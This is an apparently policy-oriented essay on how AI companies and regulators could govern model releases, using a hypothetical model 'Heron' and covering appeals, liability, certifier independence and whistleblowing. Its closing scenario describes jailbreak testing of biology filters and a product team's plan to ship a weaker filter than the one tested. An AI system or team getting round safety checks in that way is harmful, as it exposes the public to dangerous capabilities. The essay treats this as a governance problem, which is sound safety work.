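A bank that disagrees with its examiners can appeal within the agency to officials who did not make the finding. Congress has required this since 1994, along with safeguards against retaliation. Banks still seldom appeal. One likely reason is that the same examiners will be back next year, and an AI company with a regular auditor would have the same worry.

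The product team will want to appeal if the officer wrongly blocks Heron, but if she or the chief executive wrongly approves it, the people it endangers won't know they are in danger. Someone inside the process has to be able to appeal for them, and the best candidate is a reviewer who argued against the release and was overruled.

The FDA has let an overruled reviewer appeal to a more senior official before a drug went on sale. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled her reviewers and decided to approve eteplirsen, an earlier Sarepta drug for Duchenne. One reviewer, Ellis Unger, appealed to the head of the agency. The FDA delayed the approval for about two months while a panel of its scientists examined the dispute. The commissioner considered Unger's argument but deferred to Woodcock.

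Two months would be a very long wait for an AI company. The Comptroller's ombudsman normally decides a bank's appeal within 45 days, and even that would be about 40% of the usual gap between major AI releases. An appeal against a block on Heron should probably take no more than two weeks, and the model can stay off the market in the meantime.

An appeal against an approval has to finish before the launch, or it may come too late to prevent harm. The company could give the overruled officer three days to appeal and hold the release for up to two weeks while someone decides the appeal. The officer might appeal every time she is overruled, so she should have to identify a serious danger that the approval did not address.

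Whoever hears the appeal also needs to know how far to defer to the original decision. If he asks only whether a reasonable officer could have reached it, he will nearly always uphold it. If he decides everything afresh, he replaces the officer's discretion with his own, though he probably knows less about Heron. It seems best to treat facts and judgements differently. A second team can rerun a disputed test, but on a question of judgement, such as whether the model's help is "meaningful", the person hearing the appeal should usually accept the officer's answer if she applied the right criteria and dealt with the main objections.

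### What a government owes a developer

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking a person's or company's property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how this would apply to a law that required developers to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights or offering it online. They support such restrictions on dangerous models and call the due-process concerns "negligible", but they advise lawmakers to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

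This advice matters because, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a company can claim due process only for a benefit it already has a legitimate claim to, not one it merely hopes to get. If a statute says the regulator must approve any model that meets ten conditions, a developer whose model meets them has a strong claim to approval. If the regulator may approve whichever models it thinks fit, the developer probably has only a hope. An official with very wide discretion may therefore owe applicants less of a hearing than one who has to follow detailed rules. Lawmakers can avoid this odd result by writing the right to a hearing into the statute.

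A developer has a better claim to procedural protection once it holds a licence and the government wants to revoke it. To decide how much protection is due, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far a further safeguard would reduce it, and the public interest, including the burden of providing the safeguard. If a model is dangerous, the public interest may justify acting before a hearing. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a racehorse trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could suspend him before a full hearing but owed him a prompt one afterwards. The state's rules had not guaranteed this, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

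A regulator could likewise stop Heron at once, as long as it then heard the company's side within days. Mark and Scher worry more that ordinary administrative procedure will be too slow for AI.

These constitutional rules restrain governments, so Heron's safety officer owes the engineers a hearing only if company policy or a contract promises one. A person who might die in an attack that Heron made possible probably has no constitutional right to be heard before a regulator approves the release, which is another reason to let the overruled reviewer appeal.

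### A personal signature on every batch

In the European Union, a medicine maker needs a Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with practical experience. The company cannot sell a batch until she has certified that it was made and checked as the law and the medicine's authorisation require. She enters each certificate in a register. If she fails in her duties, the authorities can act against her personally, and national law may let them suspend her while they investigate.

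A Qualified Person has discretion over small departures from the manufacturing process, but not over the standards the product has to meet. Suppose a refrigerator fails during vaccine production and one batch spends three hours slightly too warm. If every test on the finished batch still meets the authorised limits, she may be able to certify it after an investigation shows that the fault almost certainly did no harm. If the vaccine's strength has fallen below its limit, she cannot certify it, however sure she is that patients would be fine.

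The person who checks vaccine batches decides whether each one matches what the regulator approved, not whether the vaccine itself is good. A batch can match and still be dangerous if the regulator missed a side effect. She also depends on records that other people keep, so a factory that falsifies its temperature logs may deceive her.

A new AI model is more like a new medicine than a new batch of an existing one, so this kind of duty is a poor fit for the main decision about Heron. It is very well suited to the many smaller changes that follow, when companies fine-tune their models, compress them to run more cheaply or replace their filters. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a version made in this way from a model below its High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in ability. An engineer could sign a statement that the version customers will get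 is the one the testers examined, with the same filters switched on. She can check this in a day and would have no excuse for signing if it were false.

### Whether liability makes officers careful or defensive

Personal liability is harder to design for someone who has to judge how dangerous a model is. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. An officer who cares only about the public should then block Heron if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

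Now suppose she thinks only of herself. If blocking a safe model would cost her *C* and missing a danger would cost her *L* on average, she will block when the chance of danger is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). Say that blocking a safe model costs her $50,000 in lost bonuses and goodwill, and missing a danger costs her $200,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that no court holds her responsible. She will then block only when the chance of danger is above 20%. Liability has made her more careful, but she is still far too lenient. The average penalty would have to be $2.5 million to bring her to the right threshold.

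If the company protects her pay and her job, a false block might hurt her only as much as losing $1,000. Her liability is still $200,000, so she will now block whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above 0.5%, which is much too cautious. A company that protects its officer this way therefore has to be careful about also making her liable for bad outcomes.

The predicted direction of the effect is probably right, even though real officers care about the public and few would do this calculation. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people under too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend. They would judge people by how they decided, not by how things turned out. An investigator would ask whether the officer disclosed the evidence, admitted what she did not know, answered warnings in writing and left her critics alone. By that test, an officer who honestly cleared Heron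 on good evidence would be protected even if a disaster followed.

This approach also has a weakness, because an officer can follow every step and still judge badly, and she may spend her time perfecting the paperwork. Personal penalties are most clearly justified for lying about a test, hiding a result or signing for a check that nobody did. An honest officer can easily avoid all of these, so the threat of a penalty gives her little reason to block safe models. The company should not be able to pay these penalties for her, because they would then deter very little.

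### Certifiers on Boeing's payroll

The FAA used to appoint many of the aircraft makers' employees who did certification work on its behalf, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected these employees and they reported to its managers.

Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while it was developing the 737 MAX, and a US House committee later published the results. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that many people with a legal duty to the regulator felt pressure from the company that paid them, though it doesn't show that this pressure caused the faults behind the two crashes.

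In 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at aircraft manufacturers to interfere with employees who do certification work, and barred manufacturers from stopping those employees from talking to the FAA. Boeing also changed whom these employees reported to. But in 2024 an expert panel set up by the FAA found that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

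A safety officer could be vulnerable in the same way. A chief executive who can't fire her may still be able to cut her budget, give her a poor review or list her deputy for redundancy. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where the team that checks software on which astronauts' lives depend has separate technical staff, managers and funding. They test independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

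Heron's officer would pass most of that test if she reported to the board's independent committee, which would set her pay and her team's budget. She could have a fixed four-year term, and the committee could dismiss her only for listed reasons, such as dishonesty or serious neglect. Any bonus would be independent of launch dates. Company shares are harder to deal with because many employees own some, but the committee could pay her in cash.

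Job security also protects an incompetent officer. Leaving "poor judgement" out of the grounds for dismissal would force the committee to keep her for years, but including it would give an impatient board a reason it could use against any officer. It is probably better to let the committee reverse her decisions while she keeps her job. An officer who hopes to be reappointed may also become more agreeable in the last year of a fixed term, which a single, longer term would avoid.

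### Ways to report a concern

The officer may herself be at fault, or may never hear about a test that someone has left out. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it may tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure that added ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. Being able to ask informally should help, because an engineer who has seen one odd result may not want to accuse anyone.

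AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that Anthropic's procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other kinds of misconduct come under separate rules that the company had not published. The procedure also seems to be open to research partners and outside evaluators, who often see things that employees overlook.

What the channel covers depends on what the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. A colleague can report a breach if an officer skips a required review of Heron, but accepting a weak argument in that review is a judgement the policy lets the officer make. Staff therefore have fewer definite breaches to report when a company relies more on discretion.

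California's SB 53 goes further in this respect. It protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law and any activity they have reasonable cause to believe creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

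The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Heron's safety officer would clearly qualify for the law's protection. An engineer who works on something else and discovers the same danger may not, though California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected crime or other violation. An outside auditor is not an employee, so she would have to rely on her contract. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. A court can order the company to stop retaliating, but a lawsuit is slow, and a dismissed researcher may lose her access to Heron long before she wins.

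### One block, from finding to final appeal

Suppose Heron's company requires its filters to stop at least 99% of a standard set of attacks on biology questions. If they don't, the safety officer has to block the release. Either side can appeal to the board's safety committee, and a new law allows a final appeal to a regulator.

On day 1, testers get forbidden answers in 14 of 400 attempts, when the rule allows four. The officer blocks the launch. In a two-page finding, she cites the rule, describes the attacks and says she will lift the block if a fresh set of 400 attempts produces no more than four failures. The head of product replies in writing on day 3 that eight of the 14 answers are in ordinary textbooks. She agrees about three and explains why she disagrees about the other five. That leaves 11 failures, so the block stands, and he appeals.

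A second team, which has not seen the first results, reruns the attacks and finds 12 failures. On day 8 the committee accepts this finding as fact. It might have distinguished textbook knowledge from dangerous help a little differently, but it upholds the officer's decision because she used the right test and answered the objection.

The engineers then produce a stricter filter, and on day 11 only three attacks get through, so it looks as though Heron can launch. A junior engineer knows that the stricter filter is too slow for ordinary customers and that the product team plans to ship the old one. She reports this anonymously. The employee who has to certify the final version doesn't need to know any biology to compare it with the one the testers used. She finds that they differ and refuses to sign.

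The chief executive asks the committee to let 50 hospitals use Heron with the old filter, because they need it to find flaws in their networks. The officer objects that someone could steal a hospital's password. On day 14 the committee votes three to two to allow the hospitals' access. Its chair writes that the hospitals will check each user's identity and that attackers are already exploiting some of the flaws. The officer appeals to the regulator the next day, which puts the release on hold.

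The regulator has two weeks to decide. Nobody disputes the tests any more, so it doesn't repeat them and asks only whether the company's rule has an exception for trusted customers. The rule has none, so on day 24 the regulator reverses the committee's decision, but adds that the company may write such an exception, publish it and apply it to later models. By then the engineers have made the stricter filter fast enough to use. The new version lets through two attacks in 400, the certifier signs, and Heron launches on day 27.

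The hospitals have waited nearly two weeks longer than the committee wanted, and some of them may have suffered attacks that Heron could have prevented. If someone later gets past the new filter with a trick that neither team thought of, the officer should face no penalty, because she reported everything she knew and followed the rule. The head of product might face one if he knew that the testers had the wrong filter.
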